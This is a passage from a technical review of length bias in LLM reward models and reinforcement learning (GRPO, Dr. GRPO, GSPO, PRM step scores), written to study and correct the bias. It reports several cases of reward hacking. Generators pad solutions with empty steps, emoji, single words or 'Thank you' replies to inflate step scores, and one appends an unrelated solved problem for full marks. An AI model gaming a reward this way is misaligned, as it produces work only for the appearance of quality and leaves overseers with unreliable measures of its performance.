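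If half the solutions are right and each wrong one has a single wrong step that passes 69.3% of the time, at most 59% of the solutions that pass are right. Writing more solutions can't raise this limit, because the scorer can't choose among those that pass. Rejecting some right solutions does less damage than passing wrong ones, since the model can write more right ones.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* therefore proposes a training method, called PRISM, that concentrates on wrong steps. It trains the scorer to rate a right continuation of a partial solution above a wrong one. Many of the wrong continuations are later steps from the same solution, which may be true but come too early. With this training, Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of right steps, up from 4.3%. On the assumptions above, the lower acceptance rate would raise the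 limit from 59% to 68%.

Padding often consists of true but misplaced statements, such as a repeated earlier step. Training a scorer with earlier steps as examples of wrong continuations might therefore teach it to score repeated steps lower. Running the padding test on a scorer trained with PRISM would help show how much of the length bias comes from over-crediting.

### How generators learn to add empty steps

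Best-of-n selection only chooses among finished solutions, but reinforcement learning changes the *generator*, the model that writes them. If the scorer rewards useless text, the generator can learn to produce much more of it than the scorer's training data contained.

Gao and colleagues showed this with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Their reward was 5 points for a correct final answer plus the sum of the step scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Every step score is positive, so each additional step increases the reward. Six empty steps that score 0.9 each add 5.4 points, more than the 5 points for a correct answer.

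In one example, the problem asked for the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The generator wrote steps that named a task without doing it, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93. Later steps were single words or emoji. Even one that scored only 0.12 increased the total, which reached 146. Since no step can score above 1, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

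The damage shows in the generator's accuracy on MATH:

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer and step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answer and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Final answer and score differences | 30.7% |
| Final answer, with clipping and differences | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from the first of five passes through the training problems, after which accuracy deteriorated further.

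The last three rows show two ways of removing the incentive to add steps. *Clipping* replaces each step score r with the smaller of r − η and 0, where η is a chosen threshold. Good steps then earn nothing and poor steps lose points, so an extra step can't increase the reward. The second method rewards each step with the difference between its own score and the next step's. For a solution of K steps, the last step earns nothing and the one before it keeps its full score, so the total is

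$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_1.$$

All the later scores cancel, so the sum no longer depends on the number of steps. Both methods prevented the collapse, but together they beat training on final answers alone by less than one point. The step scores therefore added little useful information in this test, even after Gao and colleagues removed the incentive to pad.

Simpler corrections for length were less reliable. Gao and colleagues added nonsense steps to correct solutions or repeated a step in the middle, and the longer versions received a higher total reward even with a fixed penalty for each step. Such a penalty fails whenever the reward for an empty step exceeds it. Dividing the reward by length failed in another test, in which they repeated the last sentence many times.

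### The scoring rule shapes the padding

A generator can exploit a flawed scorer without writing more steps. Cheng and colleagues compared training on the sum of the step scores with training on only the lowest one. With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates. The scorer gave high scores to introductory "thinking" steps, and the generator learned to write those without solving the problem. With only the lowest score, training remained stable for more than 200 updates and raised the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%.

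Even so, the generator began to exploit the lowest-score rule after 270 updates by writing replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. The scorer gave these replies high scores because it reads from left to right and had no information that no solution would follow. In another version, Cheng and colleagues compared each step with the average step score of other solutions to the same problem, which penalised solutions with more steps. The generator learned to put everything into one extremely long step.

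Averaging the step scores can also favour longer solutions. *ScalePRM* (2025) used a reward in which the step average counted for 40%, and generators learned to split simple operations into many small steps. If one step of a five-step solution is wrong, 80% of the steps are correct. Splitting each of the four correct steps into five makes 20 of 21 steps correct, or 95%, without fixing the mistake. The study also found that the reward model gave full marks to responses in which the generator failed to solve the problem and then appended a different problem with its correct solution.

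Similar failures occur outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, it repeated the same critique until its responses became extremely long. The reward for the critiques rose while the reward for the final judgement fell. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit video with tools, using rewards for individual steps. The model kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the step rewards to zero partway through training prevented this and gave an average score of 0.568 on three kinds of task, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone.

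Checking answers can limit the damage, though responses may also grow longer for other reasons when a program checks only the final answer. Cheng and colleagues added reference answers for a tenth of their training problems, and the average on the five benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. But when they doubled the weight of the step scores in a similar set-up with another model, training collapsed at update 365. Long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers had begun to appear four updates earlier. The answer check accepted them and the step scorer didn't penalise them, so the generator quickly learned to repeat itself.

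Correcting the scorer is another option. Zheng and colleagues applied CoLD to a scorer used in GRPO training and report higher accuracy and shorter answers on MATH-500 than with the uncorrected scorer. They tested one small generator, so it remains unclear whether the correction would still work under longer training or with a stronger model that might learn to exploit it.

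## Why does reinforcement learning change the length of answers?

Answers often get longer or shorter during reinforcement learning, even when a program checks the final answer and there is no scoring model to exploit with padding. Longer reasoning may solve more problems. Rewarded answers may also differ in length from unrewarded ones for some other reason, and training then reproduces the difference. GRPO's training objective also weights tokens differently in long and short answers, which can produce the same behaviour as a correlation in the data would.

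The debate began with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Its answers grew longer throughout training as its accuracy rose. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek attributed this growth to skills such as self-reflection, checking and backtracking.

### How a reward changes length

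Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the basic update behind these training methods:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where R is the reward for the whole answer, $a_t$ is the token at position t, $s_t$ is the text before it, and π is the probability that the model assigns to the token. Every token in an answer gets a push in proportion to the reward. The formula doesn't divide by the number of tokens.

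Training adjusts a token's probability according to the answer's reward even if the token didn't affect that reward, but over many samples these unrelated adjustments cancel out. The net adjustment depends on the average reward after the model writes the token, minus the average reward across everything it might write from the same point. A check that catches mistakes raises the chance of a right answer, so training makes it more common. Restating the question doesn't change that chance, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages it.

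Length can still change as a side effect of training. Suppose a model solves a problem either by algebra, which is reliable and long, or by trying a few numbers, which is unreliable and short. Training makes algebra more common, so the average answer gets longer, even though padding the algebra would not produce more right answers. Length can also change by chance when samples are small. If the only two right answers in a group of eight happen to be the wordiest, that update makes wordy answers more likely.

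A token limit also links length to reward, because an unfinished answer usually counts as wrong. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a limit of 8,192 tokens to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They tested it on AIME 2024 with two token limits. They also trained versions only on right answers or only on wrong ones, leaving the other kind out of each update.

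| Answers used in training | Accuracy, 32,768-token limit | Accuracy, 8,192-token limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 55.3% | 39.3% | 16.0 |
| Right and wrong | 54.4% | 51.7% | 2.8 |
| Wrong only | 54.9% | 51.0% | 3.9 |
| Right only | 49.2% | 47.9% | 1.3 |

Ordinary training (second row) added 12 points under the short limit and none under the long one. Most plausibly, the model learned to finish within 8,192 tokens rather than to solve more problems.

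In the *ShorterBetter* experiment, wrong answers were on average more than 5,000 tokens longer than right answers to the same problem. Where that pattern holds, imitating the rewarded answers should shorten a model's answers. A correlation between length and correctness among the samples is therefore a less likely explanation for steady growth in answer length like R1-Zero's.

### The division by length in GRPO

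GRPO departs from the basic update by averaging over the tokens of each answer. For a question with G sampled answers, where $o_i$ is the i-th answer and $L_i$ its length in tokens, training maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{U_i}{L_i}\right],\qquad U_i = \sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

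Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer. *Clipping* stops the update from pushing a token further once this ratio has moved more than ε in the intended direction. (Some versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model.) The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

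The earlier example left out the rescaling step, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation. With two right answers out of eight, this turns advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58. When half the answers are right, the advantages become exactly 1 and −1.

All tokens in an answer share its advantage, so each one gets a push of $A_i/L_i$, apart from the factor 1/G, which is the same for every answer:

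| Answer | Push per token, 500 tokens | Push per token, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, advantage −1 | −0.002 | −0.0002 |
| Right, advantage +1 | +0.002 | +0.0002 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out a length bias in GRPO, which divides each answer's loss by the answer's length. If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, GRPO discourages each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly, so the model learns to prefer long answers when it is wrong. When it is right, the same division favours short answers.

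These preferences can affect when a model stops only if its text so far indicates whether the answer will be right. Suppose the model has made a mistake it won't correct and is equally likely to stop at 500 tokens or continue to 5,000. Both endings get an advantage of −1, but dividing by length makes the update discourage stopping ten times as strongly as continuing, so the model learns to continue. If its work so far is correct and will stay correct, it learns to stop. Without the division, the two effects would cancel.

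At the start of a solution, the model may have no indication of whether its answer will be wrong. If length also has no effect on correctness, the pushes from right and wrong answers cancel even with the division by length, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias has little effect on training. On this reasoning, the division should mainly lengthen answers that have already gone wrong.

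### Training without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected method called *Dr. GRPO* (short for "GRPO Done Right"). It removes both divisions, which gives

$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\tilde{U}_i\right],\qquad \tilde{A}_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G),$$

where $\tilde{U}_i$ is the same sum over tokens as $U_i$, with $\tilde{A}_i$ in place of $A_i$. In practice, their code divides by a constant, such as the token limit, to keep the numbers manageable. The tokens of the two wrong answers above then get equal pushes, and the long answer as a whole gets ten times as much as the short one.

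Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers got longer under both methods while the reward was rising quickly. After the reward levelled off, answers kept getting longer with GRPO but did not grow in the same way with Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar. The paper plots these lengths and accuracies as curves without printing the values, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

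The comparison also removes two steps at once, the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. A question it solves once in eight attempts gets about 1.5 times the weight of one it solves half the time. Removing this division changes how much each question influences training, which could also affect length. A run that removed only the division by length would separate the two effects.

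The paper does give accuracies before and after training with Dr. GRPO, averaged over the same five benchmarks with a limit of 3,000 tokens:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.2% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| The same, with extra questions and answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

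Models can therefore gain a lot from reinforcement learning without the division. The table has no matching GRPO runs, so it can't show whether the division would have increased those gains.

Other teams had reproduced R1-Zero's growth in response length with PPO, whose formula doesn't divide by length. That doesn't rule out the division as a cause, because all five open-source PPO implementations that Liu, Chen and colleagues checked divide by response length anyway. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every training text has the same fixed length and the division does no harm.

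*DAPO*, a 2025 modification of GRPO, adds up the terms for all the tokens in a group and divides by the total number of tokens, so each token counts equally whether its answer is long or short. It also reduces the reward for answers that come close to the token limit, which directly pushes length down. A change in length under DAPO therefore can't be attributed to the new average alone.

### Growth among wrong answers

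If the division causes the growth in length, most of that growth should appear in wrong answers. Samineni and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with simpler methods, which raise the probability of right answers, lower the probability of wrong ones, or do both with equal weights. During training, they measured the lengths of right and wrong answers to 1,000 test puzzles.

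| Training method | Length of right answers | Length of wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | rose slightly | fell, then rose substantially | 71.4% |
| Right and wrong answers, equal weights | rose slightly | fell, then rose substantially | 65.9% |
| Right answers only | stayed about the same | similar to right answers | 53.6% |

They conclude that growth in length comes mainly from wrong answers, and that people have mistaken a side effect of the objective for better reasoning. Mu and colleagues' results fit the first claim. Cutting the token limit from 32,768 to 8,192 lowered their model's score by 3.9 points after training on wrong answers alone, but by only 1.3 after training on right answers alone. Evidently, more of the model's right answers ran past 8,192 tokens after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. The drop was also larger after training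 on wrong answers for a smaller model and on a second benchmark.

However, neither experiment isolates the effect of dividing by length. Leaving out wrong answers removes everything a model might learn from them, including how to avoid mistakes, and the Countdown model trained only on right answers was also the least accurate of the three. Samineni and colleagues' formula for the equal-weight method doesn't divide by length. If their code follows the formula, wrong answers grew longer without the division that supposedly causes this, just as they did under GRPO.

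Difficulty could also explain part of the growth. As the model improved, the puzzles it still got wrong were presumably the harder ones. Its answers to those would have been longer than average even if it had never changed how much it wrote on any puzzle.

Some of what a model learns from wrong answers is useful. Mu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three stages, raising the token limit from 8,192 to 16,384 and then to 24,576. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 40.2% when it learned only from wrong answers, compared with 40.5% when it learned from both right and wrong answers. But on Countdown, Samineni and colleagues' model solved no puzzles after training on wrong answers alone. It had solved almost none before training, so discouraging its wrong answers left it with few right ones to produce instead.

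### When the same division shortens answers

In *GSPO*, a method that Qwen's developers introduced in 2025, the division by length can have the opposite effect. GSPO replaces the separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)}\right)^{1/L_i}.$$

Its objective averages $s_iA_i$ over the answers, with clipping. The exponent introduces a division by length into the update, even though the objective doesn't show one, so each token again gets a push proportional to $A_i/L_i$.

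Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the shortening to how GSPO clips. GSPO drops every token of a right answer from the update once $s_i$ rises above an upper limit, and every token of a wrong answer once $s_i$ falls below a lower limit. Their version also used *Clip-Higher*, a technique from DAPO that sets the upper limit further from 1 than the lower limit, here 0.25% above compared with 0.2% below. Wrong answers therefore reach their limit sooner, and GSPO drops more of them. Right answers then dominate the update, and wrong answers no longer cancel their push towards shorter answers.

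One experiment tested this on a Qwen model that reads images as well as text, changing only the loss function between runs. The model's answers got longer with GRPO and much shorter with GSPO. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 39.2% to 44.0% with GRPO and to 43.6% with GSPO, so most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on longer answers.

Their own method, *LUSPO*, multiplies each answer's term by its length, which cancels the hidden division. On text problems, this made answers longer and more accurate:

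| Model | Method | Mean length | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Dr. GRPO and LUSPO both remove the division by answer length, but Dr. GRPO shortens answers while LUSPO lengthens them. The division's effect on length therefore depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the update, which in turn depends on the clipping rule and the model's accuracy.

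The choice of training problems also affects length. With GSPO, the image model's answers became much shorter when it trained on ViRL39K, a set of mostly scientific questions about diagrams and charts. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added 17,000 competition-style mathematics problems, its answers grew instead. They attribute this to the reward, since the added problems need more complex reasoning. But harder problems also produce more wrong answers, which could change the effect of the division by shifting the balance between right and wrong answers. *R²PO* keeps GRPO's division but changes how the model samples its training answers, and it reports less length bias.

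### Collapse in content moderation

A model can lose almost all of its written reasoning during reinforcement learning and still earn rewards. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether content breaks a policy. The models read the policy and the content, write out their reasoning and give a true-or-false label. When the reward depended only on the label, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, leaving a very brief or empty explanation before the label.

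When there are only two possible labels, a model can often be right with little reasoning, but a hard mathematics problem rarely allows that. If the reasoning doesn't improve the label, the reward doesn't favour keeping it. This explains why the reasoning could shrink, but not why it did. The training objective may be one cause. Liu, Lu and colleagues normalised by whole answers, following GSPO, to reduce length bias, and GSPO is the method that shortened answers in Liu, Yin and colleagues' tests. Repeating the training with Dr. GRPO would show how much of the collapse came from the task.

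Restoring the length didn't reliably restore the quality. Liu, Lu and colleagues added a reward for reasoning within a target range of lengths and measured F1, which combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score stayed at 0.49 for Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.47 to 0.54 for a Qwen2.5 model, a gain within the margin of error. When another model also graded the content of the reasoning, the scores rose to 0.61 and 0.60.

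The collapse also distorted a measure of factual accuracy. The models appeared to make fewer factual errors as training progressed, largely because shorter explanations contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

### Is growth a learned skill?

Some evidence still supports DeepSeek's original explanation, including some from its critics. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave the same 500 MATH questions to R1-Zero and to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. The table gives the average length of the models' answers in characters, excluding truncated answers.

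| Answers | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| Wrongly formatted | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

R1-Zero solved many questions that the base model got wrong, so the rows don't compare the same questions. But the answers themselves got longer, since moving questions between rows couldn't make R1-Zero's shortest category almost five times as long as the base model's longest.

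The division by length doesn't easily explain why R1-Zero's right answers grew as much as its wrong ones, since it favours short answers when they are right. It could have contributed indirectly, because a model that learns to keep writing when its work looks wrong may also do so when the work is sound but looks doubtful.

Longer answers don't necessarily mean better reflection. The base model already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, though less often than R1-Zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others. This is limited evidence against the value of reflection, because on an easy question both groups may be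 right every time. R1-Zero may also reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly, so reflective answers could be less accurate even if reflection helps.

To tell whether answers grow longer because of a learned skill or a biased objective, researchers need to measure the growth separately for right and wrong answers at equal difficulty. They could sample many answers to a fixed set of problems before and after training, and keep only the problems that had both right and wrong answers each time. Measuring how much right and wrong answers to each of these problems lengthened would prevent newly solved problems from distorting the averages. Training the model twice, once with the objective's division by length and once with a constant divisor, would isolate the objective's effect on length.

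If answers grow under GRPO because it divides the loss by response length, wrong answers should lengthen much more than right ones, and dividing by a constant instead should remove most of the growth. If the model has learned to use the extra reasoning, right answers should lengthen too, especially on problems where its accuracy rises, and the growth should persist with a constant divisor. Limiting the trained model to the answer lengths it used before training should then reduce its accuracy. Liu, Chen and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones, as did Samineni and colleagues, but neither group held problem difficulty fixed.

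## How can reliance on length be detected and removed?

The most direct way to detect reliance on length is to change the length of a solution, keep its reasoning fixed and see whether the model's output changes. Easier tests are to compare the model with a rule that uses only length, or to examine solutions that one teacher produced for one problem. To remove the reliance, developers can balance the training data or, in reinforcement learning, penalise long answers. But balancing discards data, and a badly designed penalty can teach a model that short answers are right.

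### Scoring by length alone

The easiest test is to rank solutions with known outcomes by length, calculate the AUROC of that ranking, and compare it with the AUROC of the grader, or of any other signal of correctness, on the same solutions. Althoubi recommends reporting this baseline beside every new signal, because a signal that does no better than length may be measuring only length.

Althoubi counted expressions of doubt, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500, and the count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. Length alone was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.868 with thinking on and 0.838 with thinking off. Longer answers contain more words of most kinds, including hedges, so the count may predict correctness because it reflects length rather than because a model's doubts reveal its mistakes.

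The baseline should also allow for accuracy that rises and then falls with length, which a simple ranking from short to long would miss. One way to do this is to sort the training solutions into bins by length and score each new solution by the share of training solutions in its bin that are correct.

A grader that beats the baseline may still rely on length, as the one with the 95% reliable content check did in the earlier two-cue calculation.

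### Subtracting what length predicts

A second test asks whether a signal contains anything beyond length. The developer fits a straight line that predicts the signal h from the length L, then keeps only the remainder:

$$e = h - (\hat a + \hat b L).$$

Suppose that right answers have 3,000 tokens and 30 hedges, and wrong ones have 9,000 tokens and 90 hedges. The hedge count separates them perfectly, but every answer has one hedge per 100 tokens. A regression of hedge count on length therefore predicts both counts exactly, so the residual is zero for every answer and can't be used to predict correctness.

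Real hedge counts behaved similarly. After Althoubi subtracted the part of the hedge count that length predicts, the AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Among answers of similar length, those with more hedges were evidently no more likely to be wrong.

Dividing the hedge count by length is a simpler correction, and in Althoubi's data it lowered the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.611. But it removes the length effect completely only if the count is proportional to length. Suppose a model never hedges in its first 1,000 tokens and then hedges once per 100 tokens. A 2,000-token answer has 0.5 hedges per 100 tokens and a 10,000-token answer has 0.9, so the rate still rises with length.

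Subtracting length with a straight-line fit doesn't work well when the relationship is curved. Althoubi notes that *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), which proposes a similar correction, warns that a linear fit may be insufficient for multi-step reasoning. Subtraction can also remove too much. If uncertainty makes a model both hedge and write more, subtracting length also removes information about that uncertainty. The result of 0.474 therefore shows that hedges add no information beyond length, but they may still be related to the model's uncertainty.

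### When the grader is sensitive to length

All these tests depend on the correctness labels. If the program that assigns the labels is sensitive to length, a signal that follows length will look accurate because its errors match those in the labels.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on short factual questions in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They compared eight measures of a model's uncertainty, using four models, four datasets and seven ways of grading the answers. Some of these grading methods measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

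One such grader is ROUGE-L, which combines two shares: how much of the reference appears in the answer, and how much of the answer appears in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores

$$\frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot \frac{1}{6}}{1 + \frac{1}{6}} \approx 0.29.$$

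With the common pass mark of 0.5, the grader calls this right answer wrong.

Some measures of uncertainty also penalise length. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a total probability of 0.35 and a 50-token answer only 0.005. Such a measure will appear to detect errors when ROUGE-L marks long answers wrong, even if those answers are right.

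Santilli and colleagues found that length alone was competitive with real uncertainty measures when word-matching graders scored the answers, but came last when another language model judged them. The judge models also agreed best with human labels on 450 of the answers. Santilli and colleagues prove that random grading errors don't favour any measure, whereas errors that correlate with a measure distort its ranking, and collecting more answers wouldn't remove that distortion.

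Grading a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with a reference number is mostly insensitive to length, because the comparison ignores the rest of the text. But long responses can still be marked wrong if they hit the token limit or if they ramble and the grader can't find the answer. Althoubi reports that on multiple-choice questions, responses the grader couldn't match to any answer option tended to be longer, especially for the Gemma models, and that this inflated those models' AUROC for length. Developers should therefore separately count responses that are unfinished or in which the grader can't find an answer before they test for reliance on length.

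### Comparing solutions to the same problem

A pooled AUROC can be high because the grader gives higher scores to solutions to easy problems or solutions from good teachers. The developer can rule this out by comparing only right and wrong solutions to the same problem by the same teacher, and calculating how often the right one scores higher. In the original two-teacher example, a score that rises with length has an AUROC of 0.66 on the pooled data and 0 within each teacher. Such a gap means the score reflects which teacher wrote the solution.

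This test can use only problems that have both right and wrong solutions, and these may be a minority. In Su and colleagues' data, for example, DeepScaleR got all ten answers right on most questions, so those questions would supply no pairs.

Comparing solutions to the same problem also doesn't remove causes that differ between attempts. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) describe a possible case in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause if it didn't, or the reverse. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the donation note, so an unbiased model's estimates should fall on the good side half the time. The bias is 2(p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates on the good side.

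For most models, longer reasoning went with less bias. The obvious conclusion is that thinking longer makes models more honest, but the following invented case would produce the same correlation:

| First estimate | Runs | Length in tokens | Final estimates on the good side |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the good side | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| On the bad side | 50 | 3,000 | 25 |

The model stops early when its first estimate is favorable and keeps revising when it isn't. The first estimates are unbiased, with 50 of 100 favorable, and the extra reasoning raises this to 75. The short runs have a bias of 1 and the long runs a bias of 0, even though all the bias arose in the long runs.

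Betley and colleagues found that models tend to reason longer when their first estimate is on the bad side, and they warn that the correlation may come from this selection. Claude Opus 4.7's estimates also moved towards the good side as its reasoning went on. But selection may not be the whole explanation, because Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings, which the user chooses before the model makes any estimate.

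In mathematics, a failed first attempt could play the same role as an unwelcome first estimate. It would make a solution both longer and more likely to be wrong, so length and error would still be correlated among solutions to the same problem.

### Changing the length or reversing the correlation

Editing solutions to be longer or shorter avoids this problem because the developer, not the course of the reasoning, determines the length. In such a test, Fein and colleagues require only that length make no difference to a reward model's score when correctness stays fixed, so that wordiness alone never makes a wrong answer win. Scores may still be related to length in general. Before editing, their right and wrong mathematics answers had similar average lengths of 171 and 184 words. A large initial difference would have made it harder to isolate the effect of the edit.

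A comparable experiment for a model that writes solutions is to cut its reasoning short and ask for an answer. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On MATH-500, the model kept over 90% of its right answers when given only the first three-quarters of its reasoning, about 75% when given the first half, and nearly 50% when given the first quarter.

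Han and colleagues conclude that the later steps contribute little, but removing half the reasoning lost about one right answer in four. It also turned some wrong answers into right ones. The researchers take this as a sign that extra reasoning can mislead a model, though a fresh attempt at the same problem would also correct some wrong answers.

The last test uses data in which the correlation runs the other way. If long solutions are usually right in training, the developer collects a test set in which they are usually wrong. In the two-cue calculation, length agreed with the label 80% of the time. Reversing this in the test set gives the following results:

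| Reliability of the content check | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, reversed data |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% |

The graders with weak checks follow length whenever the two cues disagree, so reversing the correlation reveals their reliance on length. Length also affects the order of the third grader's scores, and its AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.92, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this because the grader's accuracy doesn't change.

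Reversed data can differ in more than length. Short right solutions tend to come from easy problems and long wrong ones from hard problems, so a grader could do well or badly for reasons unrelated to length. Edited solutions are less natural, but they keep the problem the same. Using both kinds of test offsets some of these weaknesses.

### Balancing right and wrong solutions

One remedy is to train the grader on data in which length doesn't predict correctness. The original two-teacher example gave all of a teacher's right solutions one length and all of its wrong ones another, which leaves nothing to match. The version below keeps the same numbers of right and wrong solutions but lets their lengths overlap:

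| Solutions | Right | Wrong | Share right | After matching by teacher | After matching by teacher and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong teacher, 6,000 tokens | 720 | 30 | 96% | 73% | 50% |
| Strong teacher, 9,000 tokens | 180 | 70 | 72% | 22% | 50% |
| Weak teacher, 500 tokens | 210 | 210 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Weak teacher, 700 tokens | 90 | 490 | 16% | 30% | 50% |

To match by teacher, the developer keeps equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each: all 100 of the strong teacher's wrong solutions and a random 100 of its right ones, plus all 300 of the weak teacher's right solutions and a random 300 of its wrong ones. Long solutions as a group are now right as often as short ones. But among each teacher's solutions, the shorter ones are right far more often, so a grader can still learn to use length.

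Matching solutions by length as well as by teacher fixes this. The developer keeps 30 correct and 30 wrong solutions from the first row, 70 of each from the second, 210 of each from the third and 90 of each from the last. Half the solutions in every row are then correct, so neither the teacher nor the length predicts the label.

Both methods keep 800 of the 2,000 solutions. Matching by teacher and length removes 690 of the strong teacher's 720 correct 6,000-token solutions, which might have been the best examples of sound reasoning. It also removes the evidence that the strong teacher's 9,000-token solutions are less reliable than its 6,000-token ones. Half the solutions in the balanced set are correct, compared with 60% in the original, so a grader trained on the balanced set will underestimate how often solutions are correct.

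Weighting the solutions instead of discarding some keeps all the text, but to balance the first row, each of the 30 wrong solutions would have to count as much as 24 right ones. The grader could then learn accidental features of those 30 solutions, such as the subject of one of the problems.

The example also doesn't take the problems into account. A developer who wants to match correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem has to discard every problem that a teacher always or never solves. More sampling can recover some of these, since a teacher that is right 95% of the time will usually produce a wrong solution within a few dozen attempts. Those rare wrong solutions may be unusual in other ways, such as ending in a copying error.

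### Adding counterexamples

Adding solutions that go against the correlation avoids discarding data. In the two-teacher collection, these are short right solutions and long wrong ones. Long solutions there are right 90% of the time (900 of 1,000) and short ones 30% (300 of 1,000). Adding 500 long wrong solutions and 750 short right ones makes both groups right 60% of the time:

$$\frac{900}{1000+500} = \frac{300+750}{1000+750} = 0.6.$$

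Too many counterexamples reverse the correlation. With 2,000 long wrong solutions instead of 500, only 30% of long solutions would be right. A grader could acquire a bias against length this way, and Fein and colleagues found such a bias in several newer reward models.

The developer can make counterexamples by padding wrong solutions and shortening right ones. But if a rewriting model pads only wrong solutions, the grader can learn to recognise that model's style as a sign of a wrong answer. It is safer to write both a short and a long version of every solution, right or wrong, and give them the same label. The label then can't depend on the version's length, but this doubles the amount of training text. As with the edits used for testing, the developer has to check that rewriting didn't correct a mistake or introduce one.

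Another option is to leave the data alone and correct the score, as Zheng and colleagues do with CoLD.

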